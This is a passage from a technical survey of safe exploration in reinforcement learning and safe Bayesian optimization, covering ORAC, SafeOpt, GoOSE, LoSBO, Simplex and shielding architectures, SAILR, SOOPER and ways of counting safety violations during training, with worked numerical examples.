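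A cautious agent called WCSAC often took neither route. The paper's explanation is that WCSAC had overestimated the cost of the long route and stopped exploring before it could correct the estimate. The proposed method, ORAC, deploys a similarly cautious policy but explores with a different one, which uses a high estimate of reward and a low estimate of cost. ORAC found the long route in all ten training runs, compared with six for WCSAC. With a 10 per cent chance of a guard, it did so in eight runs, compared with three.

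ORAC is still pessimistic about chance, since it evaluates a route by its worst outcomes, and is optimistic only about what it hasn't yet learned. WCSAC is also pessimistic about chance, but adds no deliberate penalty for lack of data. The maze experiment therefore shows that optimism about cost can help a stuck agent, but it doesn't compare ORAC with a split objective such as DOPE's, which addresses the same problem with a larger reward bonus.

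ORAC's advantage was smaller on other tasks. On a Safety-Gym navigation task with a cost limit of 10, ORAC earned a reward of 34.2 and WCSAC 33.8, with nearly equal costs in the worst half of episodes (8.9 and 8.7). On a harder task, their rewards were close, but ORAC's cost in the worst half of episodes was 9.6, within the limit, while WCSAC's was 11.9. In a simulation of heating and cooling a building, ORAC had a better reward and a slightly higher cost, still within the limit.

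All of these figures describe the trained policies. ORAC gives up control over cost while it learns, and its designers say it does not guarantee safe exploration. In the three-policy example, an agent that is optimistic about cost may run the novel policy in every episode, because that policy's lowest plausible cost is zero. If its true cost is 5, each of those episodes has a cost two and a half times the limit. A split agent that runs the novel policy in a quarter of the episodes has an average cost of 2, which is the limit. Each trial of the novel policy does the same harm in both cases, but the split agent spreads the trials out. In a simulator this makes no difference, and ORAC's choice is sensible. With a real robot, the extra time may allow someone to notice the harm and stop the trials.

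Liu and colleagues also analysed a compromise for designers who know that a policy with a given slack exists but don't know which one it is. The agent uses a low estimate of cost but aims for a limit stricter than d, by a margin that shrinks roughly as 1/√k by episode k. The regret still grows as √K, and the total excess cost stays below a constant however long the agent runs, although this total lets episodes under the limit offset episodes over it. The constant can be enormous. With the dimensions of the streaming task and a slack of 4, its leading term, ignoring constants and logarithms, equals the excess cost of 11.6 million episodes that each exceed the limit by the maximum possible amount.

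## Safe Bayesian optimization

A limit on average cost is often too loose for tuning a real machine, because a single episode may exceed it. Suppose a drone's controller has a gain, a number that sets how hard the motors react when the drone tilts. If the gain is too low, the drone drifts, and if it is too high, the drone shakes and crashes. The engineer can test a gain only by flying with it, and one crash destroys the drone. The limit therefore has to hold in every trial, including those that search for the best gain.

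Bayesian optimization is a standard method for tuning with few trials. It fits a statistical model to the results so far and uses the model to choose the next setting. *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* (Stenger, Brunzema et al., 2026) recommends it for controllers with few adjustable parameters, usually under ten. Tens of experiments may then be enough, whereas deep reinforcement learning typically needs millions. Safe Bayesian optimization also requires that no trial cross a safety threshold.

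This is a bandit problem because each trial starts afresh. But there may be hundreds of settings and only twenty trials, so the agent has to judge settings it has never tried.

### A prediction at every setting

A Gaussian process is a statistical model that predicts a score for every setting and gives a standard deviation s, which measures the uncertainty of the prediction. The designer chooses a kernel, a formula for how closely the scores at two settings are related. With the usual kernels, this relation weakens with distance, so a trial gives the model a lot of information about nearby settings and almost none about distant ones.

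The confidence interval at each setting is the prediction ± β·s. The multiplier β controls the interval's width, much as the error rate δ did for simple averages. UCB can use these intervals unchanged, but it may pick an unsafe setting.

### How SafeOpt chooses a trial

SafeOpt, from Sui, Gotovos and colleagues (2015), in *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes*, uses both ends of the interval. In its basic form, one score measures both performance and safety, and a setting is safe if its true score is at least h. The designer also supplies a number L, the most that the score can change per unit of distance between settings. The algorithm works as follows:

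1. It starts from a seed, one or more settings already known to be safe.
2. After each trial, it updates the interval at every setting. If an old end was tighter than the new one, it keeps the old end.
3. It adds to the safe set every setting x′ that lies close enough to a safe setting x, meaning that *lower end at x* − L·(distance from x to x′) ≥ h.
4. It lists the candidate maximizers. These are the safe settings whose upper end is at least as high as the highest lower end in the safe set, so they may still be the best.
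5. It lists the expanders. These are the safe settings x for which *upper end at x* − L·(distance from x to x′) ≥ h for some x′ outside the safe set. If the score at x turned out as high as it plausibly could, the safe set would grow.
6. It tries the setting with the widest interval among the maximizers and expanders.

When the search ends, SafeOpt recommends the safe setting with the highest lower end.

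Take a controller with one dial, numbered from 1 upwards. Scores below 40 are unsafe, setting 1 is known to be safe, and the score changes by at most 10 from one setting to the next. Before any trial, the Gaussian process predicts 50 everywhere, with s = 10. Its kernel gives neighbouring settings a correlation of 0.88, settings two apart 0.61 and settings three apart 0.32. The measurement noise has a standard deviation of 1, and β is 2. The intervals develop like this:

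| Setting | After trial 1 (setting 1 scores 60) | After trial 2 (setting 2 scores 66) | After trial 3 (setting 4 scores 52) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57.9 to 61.9 | 58.2 to 61.9 | 58.4 to 61.9 |
| 2 | 49.2 to 68.3 | 63.7 to 67.7 | 63.7 to 67.3 |
| 3 | 40.1 to 72.0 | 59.9 to 72.0 | 59.9 to 64.6 |
| 4 | 34.3 to 72.1 | 49.5 to 72.1 | 50.3 to 54.2 |
| 5 | 31.5 to 71.2 | 39.7 to 71.2 | 39.7 to 51.8 |
| Safe set | 1 and 2 | 1 to 4 | 1 to 5 |
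| Next trial | 2 | 4 | 5 |

After the first trial, the lower end of the interval at setting 1 is 57.9. Setting 2 must therefore score at least 47.9, which is safe, but setting 3 might score as little as 37.9. SafeOpt tries setting 2 because its interval is wider than setting 1's. UCB would have tried setting 4, which has the highest upper end but might score 34.3. LCB would have repeated setting 1.

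After the second trial, SafeOpt certifies every setting up to 4 as safe, since 63.7 − 20 = 43.7. Setting 4 might still be the best, so SafeOpt tries it, and the result is disappointing. The lower end of the confidence interval there, 50.3, is just high enough to certify setting 5 as safe.

Setting 5 cannot be the best, because its upper end of 51.8 is below the lower end at setting 2. SafeOpt tries it anyway because a good result might show that setting 6 is safe. Suppose setting 5 scores 44. Its upper end drops to 46.0, and even a true score that high would guarantee only 36 at setting 6. SafeOpt therefore stops expanding and uses the remaining trials on settings 2 and 3.

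SafeOpt thus uses the lower end to determine what it may try and the upper end to determine what is worth trying. Sui and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every trial is safe and the recommendation eventually comes within a chosen margin ε of the best score the search can reach. Halving ε more than quadruples the bound on the number of trials.

They compared SafeOpt with a simpler rule, UCB restricted to the safe set, on 100 random functions with 100 starting points each. SafeOpt came closer to the best reachable score on average. The simpler rule sometimes got stuck because it ignored poor settings at the edge of the safe set, as it would have ignored setting 5. They also tested the algorithms on records of 351 electrical stimulations of rats with spinal cord injuries. Unrestricted UCB soon picked stimulations below the safety threshold, while SafeOpt safely explored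 much of the reachable range. *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes* (2015) applied the method to flying robots, and Stenger and colleagues list later uses on rotary drives, a pendulum and legged robots.

### Better settings beyond an unsafe gap

Suppose the dial goes up to 11. The true score is 36 at settings 6 and 7, then rises to 70 at setting 11. SafeOpt will never find setting 11, because it can certify a setting only from a safe neighbour, and no setting on the near side of the gap scores high enough. More trials don't help, because they only make its existing score estimates more precise.

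Sui and colleagues therefore measure SafeOpt against the best *reachable* setting. They build the reachable set by starting from the seed and repeatedly adding every setting that the true scores of settings already in the set could certify with a margin ε, until no more qualify. An algorithm that learns scores only to within ε and relies on the same slope limit can't certify anything outside this set. On a single dial, even a gap one setting wide stops the search, because the slope limit guarantees less about settings farther from the evidence. With two dials, the search can sometimes go around the gap.

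The choice of seed therefore matters a good deal. *Collaborative Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2026), on mobile networks, warns that a poor seed combined with cautious exploration can leave the search at the best setting within a small region. A seed is often easy to find, but it may be a poor one. Baumann, Kowalczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Safety and optimality in learning-based control at low computational cost*, give the example of a robot arm that must reach a target without hitting an obstacle. Settings that barely move the arm won't reach the target, but they are safe and enough to start from. An engineer can also take a seed from a simulation, or supply a second seed on the far side of a suspected gap.

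### Expanding only where it helps

SafeOpt spends trials on the edge of the safe set even where a better setting is unlikely to lie beyond it. With several parameters, the edge is large, and exploring most of it doesn't help find a better setting. Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause (2019), in *Safe Exploration for Interactive Machine Learning*, address this with GoOSE (goal-oriented safe exploration). GoOSE maintains a pessimistic set of settings that are safe according to their lower confidence bounds, and an optimistic set of settings that could be safe according to their upper confidence bounds.

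An ordinary optimizer that ignores safety proposes a setting from the optimistic set. If the proposal is in the pessimistic set, GoOSE allows the trial. Otherwise, it runs safe trials that could help show that the proposal is safe, until the proposal either enters the pessimistic set or leaves the optimistic one. If it leaves the optimistic set, the optimizer proposes another setting. The worst-case guarantee resembles SafeOpt's, but GoOSE explores the edge of the pessimistic set only when a proposal requires it.

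In tests on random functions of one and two variables, GoOSE converged faster than SafeOpt, especially with two. Turchetta and colleagues also simulated a Mars rover finding a safe route to a goal on real terrain maps, in 64 scenarios at 16 sites. The rover could climb 30-degree slopes, but they set the limit at 25 degrees. To find a first route, GoOSE needed 30.0 per cent as many samples as a method that explores the whole safe region. A method that heads for the goal but can miss an existing route needed 38.4 per cent. Its travel cost was only 0.7 per cent of the full-exploration method's, against 12.7 per cent for GoOSE, so a team short of battery power might prefer it.

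*Safe Stochastic Explorer* (2026) extends the two sets to environments where movement is partly random. The sets include a state only if the agent can also reach it and return from it safely.

### The bound that practitioners guess

The safety theorem requires β to be large enough for the intervals to hold everywhere, throughout the search. The correct β depends on B, an upper bound on the unknown function's norm under the chosen kernel. This norm measures complexity and is larger when the function varies more, or more abruptly, than expected under the kernel. Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024) argue in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* that nobody knows how to derive B from realistic engineering knowledge.

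After the first trial in the dial example, the formula in the 2015 theorem gives a multiplier β of at least 136 at an error rate of 5 per cent, so an algorithm that used it would make no progress. Fiedler and colleagues recommend a newer formula, which sets β to B plus a term computed from the data, here 3.9. If B is 5, the lower end at setting 1 is 51.0, and SafeOpt may try setting 2. If B is 20, the lower end is 36.1, and SafeOpt must score 60 at setting 1 five more times before it may try setting 2.

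According to Fiedler and colleagues, every implementation they knew of had avoided the problem by fixing β at a value such as 2, 3 or 4. Turchetta and colleagues also fixed it, at 3, in the GoOSE experiments. The theorem no longer applies when β is fixed this way. To test whether safety is also lost, Fiedler and colleagues generated 100 functions with a true norm of 10 and ran each version 10,000 times per function, with 20 trials per run and a target error rate of 1 per cent where the version uses one. The last column gives the score of the recommended setting, where 0 is the safety threshold and 100 is the highest score anywhere on the function.

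| Version | Runs that never started exploring | Runs with a violation, average | Runs with a violation, worst function | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| β fixed at 2 | 1.93% | 3.95% | 28.62% | 88.75 |
| B guessed as 2.5 | 3.16% | 0.86% | 13.38% | 88.76 |
| B correct, 10 | 30.40% | 0 | 0 | 82.45 |
| B guessed as 20 | 68.34% | 0 | 0 | 76.69 |
| LoSBO | 0.02% | 0 | 0 | 90.90 |

The column for the worst function matters most, because a practitioner has one machine and can't average over a hundred. When the guess of B is four times too low, the average failure rate looks acceptable, but more than one run in eight fails on the worst function. A guess twice too high is safe, but two runs in three never start. The theorem is so cautious that almost a third of the runs are blocked even when B is correct and its other assumptions hold.

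These simulations use one-dimensional functions, but there is also evidence from hardware. Stenger and colleagues report that most practical applications still fix β at a constant such as 2 or 3, and that one team had safety violations after choosing unsuitable kernel settings. They judge that such choices often void the guarantees but may still produce usefully cautious behaviour, which seems a fair description of SafeOpt in practice. *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (2025) makes the stronger claim that control engineers cannot ensure safety in practice as long as it depends on a numerical bound on the norm.

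### Replacing the guess

The last row of the table is Fiedler and colleagues' own remedy, LoSBO, or Lipschitz-only safe Bayesian optimization. It takes the Gaussian process out of the safety decision. With E as a bound on the measurement error, a new setting is allowed if

*measured score* − E − L·(distance) ≥ h

If errors on the dial never exceed 2 points, a first score of 60 guarantees that setting 2 scores at least 48. This guarantee holds with certainty, and the proof takes one line. The Gaussian process still chooses among the allowed settings, so a poor β can slow the search but can't make it unsafe.

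LoSBO's safety depends entirely on L and E being correct. If the score on the dial could really change by 30 per step, setting 2 might score 28 after the same first trial. In the experiments, Fiedler and colleagues calculated L from the true function and added 10 per cent, which a practitioner couldn't do because the function is unknown. Estimating L from trials doesn't solve the problem, since those trials would already have to be safe. Still, an engineer can make a sensible estimate of how fast a machine's behaviour changes with a dial, for example from a simulation, but has little basis for estimating a norm. LoSBO also gives up SafeOpt's guarantee of finding the best reachable setting. Fiedler and colleagues suspect that it fails to explore properly in some unusual cases, though they found none.

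Another difficulty is that SafeOpt checks every setting on a grid, and a hundred values for each of three parameters already make a million settings. Fiedler and colleagues' second method, LoS-GP-UCB, keeps LoSBO's safety rule but searches the allowed region without a grid. It did slightly worse than LoSBO with one parameter. On test functions with two, six and ten parameters, they compared it only with random search, which is a weak baseline. According to *Safe Bayesian Optimization for the Control of High-Dimensional Embodied Systems* (2024), safe methods may struggle to enlarge the safe region at all with more than ten parameters.

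Baumann and colleagues' CoLSafe also relies on a known L, but it replaces the Gaussian process with a weighted average of nearby results, which takes much less computation as data accumulate. In a simulation of a seven-joint robot arm that had to avoid an obstacle, its safe set had stopped growing by trial 60, while SafeOpt's grew more slowly. On the real arm, CoLSafe tuned three gains without a failure and improved faster than SafeOpt. A drawback of the averaging is that the intervals never become narrower than a limit set by L and the averaging distance, however many trials the engineer runs.

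Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces*, keep the norm and estimate it. Their algorithm generates random functions that agree with the data so far, and sets B near the top of the range of their norms. By their formula, 64 random functions are enough to give a B that exceeds the true norm with probability 0.9, at 99 per cent confidence. The theorem assumes that the true function's norm comes from the same distribution as the random ones. The engineer therefore has to trust that the machine resembles the generated functions, instead of guessing B. Tokmak and colleagues tested the algorithm in simulation and on a real inverted pendulum.

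Later variants mostly change other parts. *Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming* (2025) allows many kinds of measurement noise but still takes the norm as an input. *Safe Bayesian Optimization with Counterfactual Policies* (2026) adjusts β after each trial, based on whether the trial violated the limit and how often the designer will tolerate violations. The initial β doesn't need to be correct, but the algorithm detects that β is too small only after a violation, which is more acceptable for a recommender system than for a drone. SafeOpt and LoSBO also assume that the machine stays the same from trial to trial. TVSafeOpt, a time-varying version of SafeOpt, relaxes this assumption.

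## Shields and backup controllers around an optimistic learner

GoOSE separates proposing a trial from checking its safety, and shields and backup controllers extend this split to agents whose actions have effects over many steps. The learner can pursue reward as optimistically as its designers like, because a component outside it overrides any action after which the agent could no longer be kept safe. The designers have to trust only that component, which is usually much simpler than the learner.

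### The Simplex architecture

Control engineers used this arrangement well before they applied it to learning agents. They call it the Simplex architecture, and *S3A* (2012) gives its principle as "using simplicity to control complexity" and lists uses in pacemakers, remote-controlled cars and avionics. It has three parts:

- a high-performance controller that nobody has verified, such as a neural network;
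- a simpler backup controller that engineers have certified as safe;
- a decision module that monitors the system and switches between the two.

The backup can be very simple. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) gives the example of Auto GCAS, an aircraft system that prevents collisions with the ground. Its safety controller performs a preset roll and pull. The module can also return control once the system is safe and stable again, as *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) describes.

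The switch has to happen while the backup can still keep the system safe. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) calls a state recoverable if the backup, starting there, keeps the system in recoverable states forever. A common rule shrinks the set of recoverable states by the distance the system could travel before the next check. If a falling drone's backup needs 5 metres to stop the fall and the drone can drop another half metre between checks, the module switches at 5.5 metres above the ground.

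The guarantee holds only if the backup and the decision module run correctly in every control cycle. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) points out that an operating-system fault that crashes either of them removes the protection. *S3A* describes one remedy, which is to run both on a separate chip.

Certifying the backup in advance is also difficult, because many of the best control methods are hard to verify. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) replaces this certification with checks while the system runs. One case study used neural networks to provably prevent collisions in groups of simulated F-16 aircraft, even though the networks sometimes issued unsafe commands.

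### Shielding

A Simplex module depends on what one particular backup can do. Shielding depends on whether *any* course of action could still keep the system safe. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, brought the idea to learning agents. Their method works as follows:

1. The designer writes the safety rule in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about time, such as "whenever a valve opens, it stays open for at least three seconds".
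2. The designer supplies a coarse model of what each action might lead to.
3. A program treats the problem as a game in which the environment always picks the worst possible outcome. It discards the forbidden states, then every state where each available action might lead to a discarded one, and repeats this until nothing more drops out.
4. In each remaining state, the shield allows only the actions that cannot lead to a discarded state.

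Alshiekh and colleagues illustrate the need to plan ahead with a car heading for a cliff. Suppose the car is travelling along a row of cells at speed 3, with 9 cells left before the edge. At each step it can raise its speed by 1, keep it or lower it by 1, then it advances as many cells as its new speed.

| Action | New speed | Cells left | Cells needed to stop | Shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerate | 4 | 5 | 3 + 2 + 1 = 6 | blocks |
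| Hold | 3 | 6 | 2 + 1 = 3 | allows |
| Brake | 2 | 7 | 1 | allows |

The shield blocks acceleration because the car could then no longer stop before the edge, even though it would still be five cells away and would break no rule at this step.

The shield can sit before the learner and give it a list of safe actions, or after the learner and correct unsafe choices. The safety guarantee doesn't depend on how the learner works, and the learner can explore freely among the allowed actions. Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues (2022), in *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, note that shielding interferes less than Simplex does. If the learner in the example tried to accelerate, a Simplex module with a braking backup would brake, while a shield would let the learner either brake or hold its speed.

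### Probabilistic shields

When outcomes are partly random, there may be no perfectly safe action, and a strict shield would block everything. Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2020), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*, therefore use a relative threshold. For each action, they compute the lowest probability of a violation that the agent could achieve afterwards by acting as safely as possible. The shield allows an action if

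δ × (risk of the action) ≤ risk of the safest action

where δ lies between 0 and 1. With δ = 0.5, an action may be up to twice as risky as the safest one. If the safest action has a risk of 2 per cent, the limit is 4 per cent, but if the safest has a risk of 30 per cent, the limit is 60. The rule always leaves the agent something to do, but it doesn't cap the total risk. The calculation also assumes safe behaviour later on, so a series of poor but permitted choices can still end badly.

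The shield looks only a limited number of steps ahead (ten in these experiments). Over an unlimited future, the probability of a violation is often 1 whatever the agent does, and the model's errors add up with each step it predicts.

Jansen and colleagues tested the method on the arcade game Pac-Man, where a violation means that a ghost catches the player. During 300 training games on a small maze with one ghost, the agent won 84 per cent of games with the shield and 4 per cent without it. With three ghosts, it won 7 per cent with the shield and 1 per cent without it. With four, it won none either way, because the shield looked only ten steps ahead, which wasn't enough to keep the ghosts from surrounding the player. The average score with four ghosts was still higher with the shield, at 340 compared with −129 without it.

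A strict threshold can also reduce performance. Könighofer and colleagues found that in two-player Snake, a shield that blocked almost any risk kept the agent away from apples near its opponent. The opponent could then finish first. Jansen and colleagues suggest loosening the shield whenever the agent stops making progress and tightening it afterwards.

### Teaching the learner to avoid the backup

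If a shield silently replaces bad actions, the learner has little reason to stop proposing them. *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention* (Wagener, Boots and Cheng, 2021) introduces SAILR, which penalizes each intervention. SAILR estimates how much an action would raise the risk compared with letting the backup act now, and the backup takes over if the increase exceeds a threshold. The real agent continues under the backup's control, but in the learner's training data the episode ends there with a reward of −1. An ordinary learning algorithm can then learn to avoid interventions without handling a safety constraint.

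The guarantee covers the trained policy *without* the backup. If the algorithm comes within ε of the best result on the modified problem, the policy's probability of becoming unsafe exceeds the backup's by at most ε. Its loss of reward against any comparison policy is at most

2P / (1 − γ) + ε

where γ is the discount factor and P is the probability that the backup would have overridden the comparison policy. With γ = 0.99 and rewards of at most 1 per step, the highest possible total is 100. If P is 0.1, the loss can be as large as 20, and if P is 0.5, the bound guarantees nothing. Wagener and colleagues describe this as the price of limiting where the agent can explore. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* objects that the guarantee depends on interventions becoming rare, and that SAILR comes with no formal conditions under which they do.

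### SOOPER: a backup that the agent outgrows

The method in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, called SOOPER, starts from a cautious policy that designers have trained in a simulator or on old data. This policy is both the backup and the learner's starting point. At each step the learner proposes an action, and the backup takes over if

cost so far + pessimistic forecast ≥ d

where d is the budget for the episode. The forecast is the expected cost of taking the proposed action and then following the *backup* for the rest of the episode. It adds a penalty for each step at which the learned model of the environment is uncertain, and it discounts later costs.

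Suppose a car has a budget of 10 and has used 4. Its learner proposes a tight line past an obstacle. The model predicts a further cost of 3, and the penalty adds another 4 because the model is uncertain about that stretch of track. The total of 11 exceeds the budget, so the backup drives instead. After more laps the penalty has dropped to 1, which brings the total to 8, and the learner may take the line. Only the learner's next action has to leave the backup enough of the budget. Its later plans don't enter the calculation, so they can be as reckless as its optimism makes them.

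The learner trains inside the learned model, where each handover ends the episode with a final reward equal to the least the backup could plausibly earn from that point. If that reward is 20 and the learner can find a safe route worth 35, it gains 15 by avoiding the handover. If there is no better safe route, it loses nothing by handing over. When the researchers removed these early endings in two tasks, the agent kept incurring high costs because it could not learn from its training when the backup would step in.

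Optimism comes from a bonus for visiting uncertain situations, which also helps the agent learn that more behaviour is safe. ActSafe explores first and pursues reward later, but SOOPER does both at once, so its analysis can bound the reward lost during learning as well as guarantee the quality of the final policy.

### SOOPER's guarantees and tests

The first theorem states that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the expected cost stays within the budget in every episode. The second bounds the total regret over N episodes, up to constants, by

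Γ^(7/2) · √N

where Γ measures how much the observations can reveal about the environment. The average regret shrinks to zero only if Γ grows more slowly than about N^(1/7), which holds for very smooth environments but not for all.

The theorems need strong assumptions. The environment must have Gaussian noise and change smoothly, with known bounds, including the one on the function's norm that was hard to choose in safe Bayesian optimization. The backup must satisfy the budget in every environment that is plausible at the start. It must also incur no more cost from any state than the best permitted policy would; otherwise the rule might keep blocking that policy.

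The safety theorem also gives a formula for the uncertainty penalty. With a maximum cost and kernel value of 1, γ = 0.99, four state dimensions, β = 2 and a noise level of 0.1, the penalty is 5,940 per unit of uncertainty. An uncertainty of 0.001 would add almost 6 to the forecast at each step, more than half the budget in the car example. The experiments use neural networks, which the theorems don't cover, and treat the penalty as an adjustable setting.

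The researchers tested the practical version on five simulated tasks. They trained its backup with the wrong physics, such as a pole of the wrong length, and then let it learn in the correct simulation. They compared SOOPER with SAILR and two standard methods for constrained problems, using five random seeds. Only SOOPER stayed within the cost limit throughout learning in all five tasks, and its final reward matched or exceeded that of every competitor that stayed within the limit. It also stayed safe when the researchers added random errors of up to 0.25 to actions that ranged from −1 to 1.

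In the hardware test, a remote-controlled race car had to reach a goal behind three tyres. Starting from a policy trained in a simulator, SOOPER roughly doubled the reward over five runs and kept the cost within the limit throughout. It also improved safely from a backup trained on about ten minutes of recorded driving. The hardware results are better evidence than simulation alone, but the reported simulation costs are averages over batches of 128 trajectories, which can hide a bad episode.

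The researchers also varied the penalty in one simulated task, swinging up a pole on a cart. Larger penalties kept the cost within the limit more reliably but earned a little less reward. One task isn't enough to show that extra pessimism always reduces reward so little.

A good backup also speeds up learning. In one navigation task, the goal was shrunk to half its original size. SOOPER with a backup that could already reach the larger goal learned much faster than SAILR with a backup that only braked. Agents that learned their own policy from scratch did not succeed within 200 episodes, whichever backup they used.

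### Every shield needs a model

SOOPER learns its model but needs a safe policy to start with, whereas a classical shield doesn't require such a policy but needs a model of the dangers.

The model can be coarse. Alshiekh and colleagues require only that it be conservative, meaning that it includes everything the real environment might do. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (Carr, Junges and colleagues, 2022) shows that a shield that only has to avoid bad states doesn't need probabilities, just a list of possible transitions that includes every real one. One omitted transition can void the guarantee, and a complete list may become incomplete if the environment changes.

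Large state spaces also make shields hard to compute. The safety model for Jansen and colleagues' Pac-Man had about 10¹² states even after they left out the dots the player collects, compared with 10⁵⁰ for the full game. Their largest shield took about six hours to compute. Könighofer and colleagues instead compute the shield during play, only for situations the agent is about to reach. In Snake, this took less than a second for up to 17 steps of foresight, but the time grew exponentially with the number of steps. They also give no upper limit on the computing time, so the method suits agents that can safely wait for an answer, like a warehouse robot at a crossing, but often not a car in traffic.

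### What happens when the shield comes off

A designer may want to remove the shield after training because it is too restrictive or too slow. Two studies from 2022 seem to disagree about whether this is safe.

Könighofer and colleagues trained four agents to play Snake with a reward that encouraged risky attacks. One trained without a shield, one with an ordinary shield, and two with "informed" shields, which also gave the learner a penalty of 100 for every blocked action. Each agent then played 1,000 games with a shield and 1,000 without.

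| Training | Wins without shield | Wins with shield |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 870 | 913 |
| Ordinary shield | 698 | 906 |
| Informed shield, strict | 776 | 919 |
| Informed shield, lenient | 741 | 925 |

When the agents were tested without shields, the one that had trained without a shield performed best because it had learned from its own collisions. Penalizing the shielded agents for blocked actions during training helped, but not enough to match it. Könighofer and colleagues suggest that a penalty for an action that might lead to a collision several steps later is a less clear learning signal than a collision. This casts some doubt on how easily SAILR's guarantee carries over to practice, although SAILR ends the episode when it intervenes, which is a stronger signal.

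Carr and colleagues report that agents can stay safe after their shield is removed. They trained agents for 5,000 episodes in six grid worlds where the agent sees only part of its surroundings. In some runs they switched the shield off after 1,000 episodes, either at once or by gradually lowering the probability of applying it from 1 to 0. The table gives the average number of violations.

| Training | During learning | After learning |
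|---|---|---|
| No shield | 3,153 | 1,023 |
| Shield kept on | 0 | 0 |
| Sudden switch-off | 1,867 | 502 |
| Gradual switch-off | 27 | 5 |

The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because Könighofer and colleagues removed the shield from agents that had finished learning, whereas Carr and colleagues let their agents keep learning from mistakes. Even with continued learning, removing the shield suddenly caused many violations. Removing it gradually worked far better, probably because the agent was occasionally penalized while the shield still caught most errors. Gradual removal still allowed a few violations, so it suits cases where a violation is unfortunate but not disastrous. SOOPER avoids the problem by keeping its backup in place and using it less as learning goes on.

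### Learning the shield while exploring

Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, assume that the designer knows which transitions are possible but not how likely they are. The agent learns with a shield, and every 1,000 episodes a program uses the agent's records to update intervals for the transition probabilities and compute a new shield. The shield normally allows an action if the agent could then stay safe for the next 100 steps with probability at least 95 per cent. If no action qualifies, it allows those within one percentage point of the safest.

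Because the risk estimates are intervals, the shield itself can be pessimistic or optimistic. Suppose an action's risk lies somewhere between 10 and 30 per cent and the limit is 20 per cent. A *robust* shield uses the upper figure and blocks the action, while an *optimistic* shield uses the lower one and allows it. Like option B, a robust shield can keep the agent from collecting the data that would unblock an untried action.

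To improve its safety component, the agent ignores the shield in 5 per cent of its steps and picks an action at random from the full list. That is about five unprotected actions in a 100-step episode. When Brorholt and colleagues restricted these random actions to the ones the shield allowed, agents in two of the five test environments missed better routes. Because the method relies on unsafe exploration, it can't guarantee that training will be free of violations.

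In most environments, the number of violations during training was about the same as with an "oracle" shield computed from the true probabilities. The final policies were much safer than unshielded ones in the two environments with the greatest danger. In "crossroads", the agent chooses between a safe road and a more rewarding one that may fail at any step. In "gravity", it visits checkpoints near a gravity well. The results depended heavily on how many steps ahead the shield looked:

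| Steps ahead | Crossroads: reward | Crossroads: unsafe episodes | Gravity: reward | Gravity: unsafe episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No shield | 9.57 | 40.1% | 30.35 | 99.2% |
| 6 | 9.57 | 40.1% | 24.61 | 47.1% |
| 50 | 9.57 | 40.1% | 19.36 | 13.2% |
| 100 | 5.12 | 0.0% | 8.27 | 4.0% |
| 200 | 5.12 | 0.0% | 1.24 | 1.5% |

A shield that looked 75 or fewer steps ahead made no difference at the crossroads. In gravity, the oracle shield earned 19.86 with 4.5 per cent of episodes unsafe. The learned shield earned less than half of that at a similar level of safety, so an agent can lose much of its reward by not knowing the probabilities.

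The robust shield wasn't always the safer choice. In a simulation of collision avoidance between aircraft, 8.3 per cent of the final policy's episodes were unsafe, above the shield's threshold of 5 per cent. The shield mostly fell back on the safest available actions. It also kept the agent on a mediocre early route, because the intervals there were narrower than those for routes it had hardly tried. An optimistic shield let the agent explore other routes.

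Updating the shield more often didn't reliably help either. In the aircraft task, 12.9 per cent of episodes were unsafe with updates every 250 episodes, compared with 7.0 per cent with updates every 2,000. In the gravity task, the frequent updates gave a perfectly safe policy with a negative reward, while the infrequent ones gave a reward of 12.92 with 8.2 per cent of episodes unsafe. Brorholt and colleagues found no update interval that was best in every case. They suggest starting with an optimistic shield to encourage exploration and raising the safety threshold over time, which would concentrate the risk in the early episodes.

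## Counting safety violations during training or only afterwards

ORAC, which explores using an optimistic estimate of cost, and SOOPER, which keeps a backup policy ready, both met their cost limits on most of the tasks described above. But ORAC's results are for the trained policy, while SOOPER's cover all of training. An optimistic method can break the limit thousands of times before it learns a policy that respects it, and a count taken only after training leaves those violations out. A pessimistic method can respect the limit from the first episode but end with a policy that earns little reward, so it can look successful if only violations during training are reported.

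### Five measures

Suppose training lasts K episodes of H steps each and the cost limit is d. Write C_k for the expected cost of the policy that the agent uses in episode k. There are five common ways to judge safety:

- the final policy's cost: C_final, which should be at most d;
- the cost rate: (C₁ + C₂ + … + C_K) / (K·H);
- the signed sum of violations: (C₁ − d) + (C₂ − d) + … + (C_K − d);
- the sum of positive parts: max(0, C₁ − d) + max(0, C₂ − d) + … + max(0, C_K − d);
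- no violation in any episode: C_k ≤ d for every k.

Ray, Achiam and Amodei introduced the cost rate in 2019, together with the Safety Gym tasks, in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. Their cost limit was 25 per episode of 1,000 steps, so a run that meets the limit on average has a cost rate of at most 0.025. They preferred the rate to a sum of violations because it counts every unsafe event, including those below the limit, and because it allows comparisons between runs of different lengths.

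Here is how three imaginary training runs score, each with 1,000 episodes of 1,000 steps and a limit of 25:

| Cost per episode | Final cost | Cost rate | Signed sum | Positive parts | Episodes over the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 25 | 25 | 0.025 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 50 and 0 in turn | 0 | 0.025 | 0 | 12,500 | 500 |
| 200 for 100 episodes, then 5 | 5 | 0.0245 | −500 | 17,500 | 100 |

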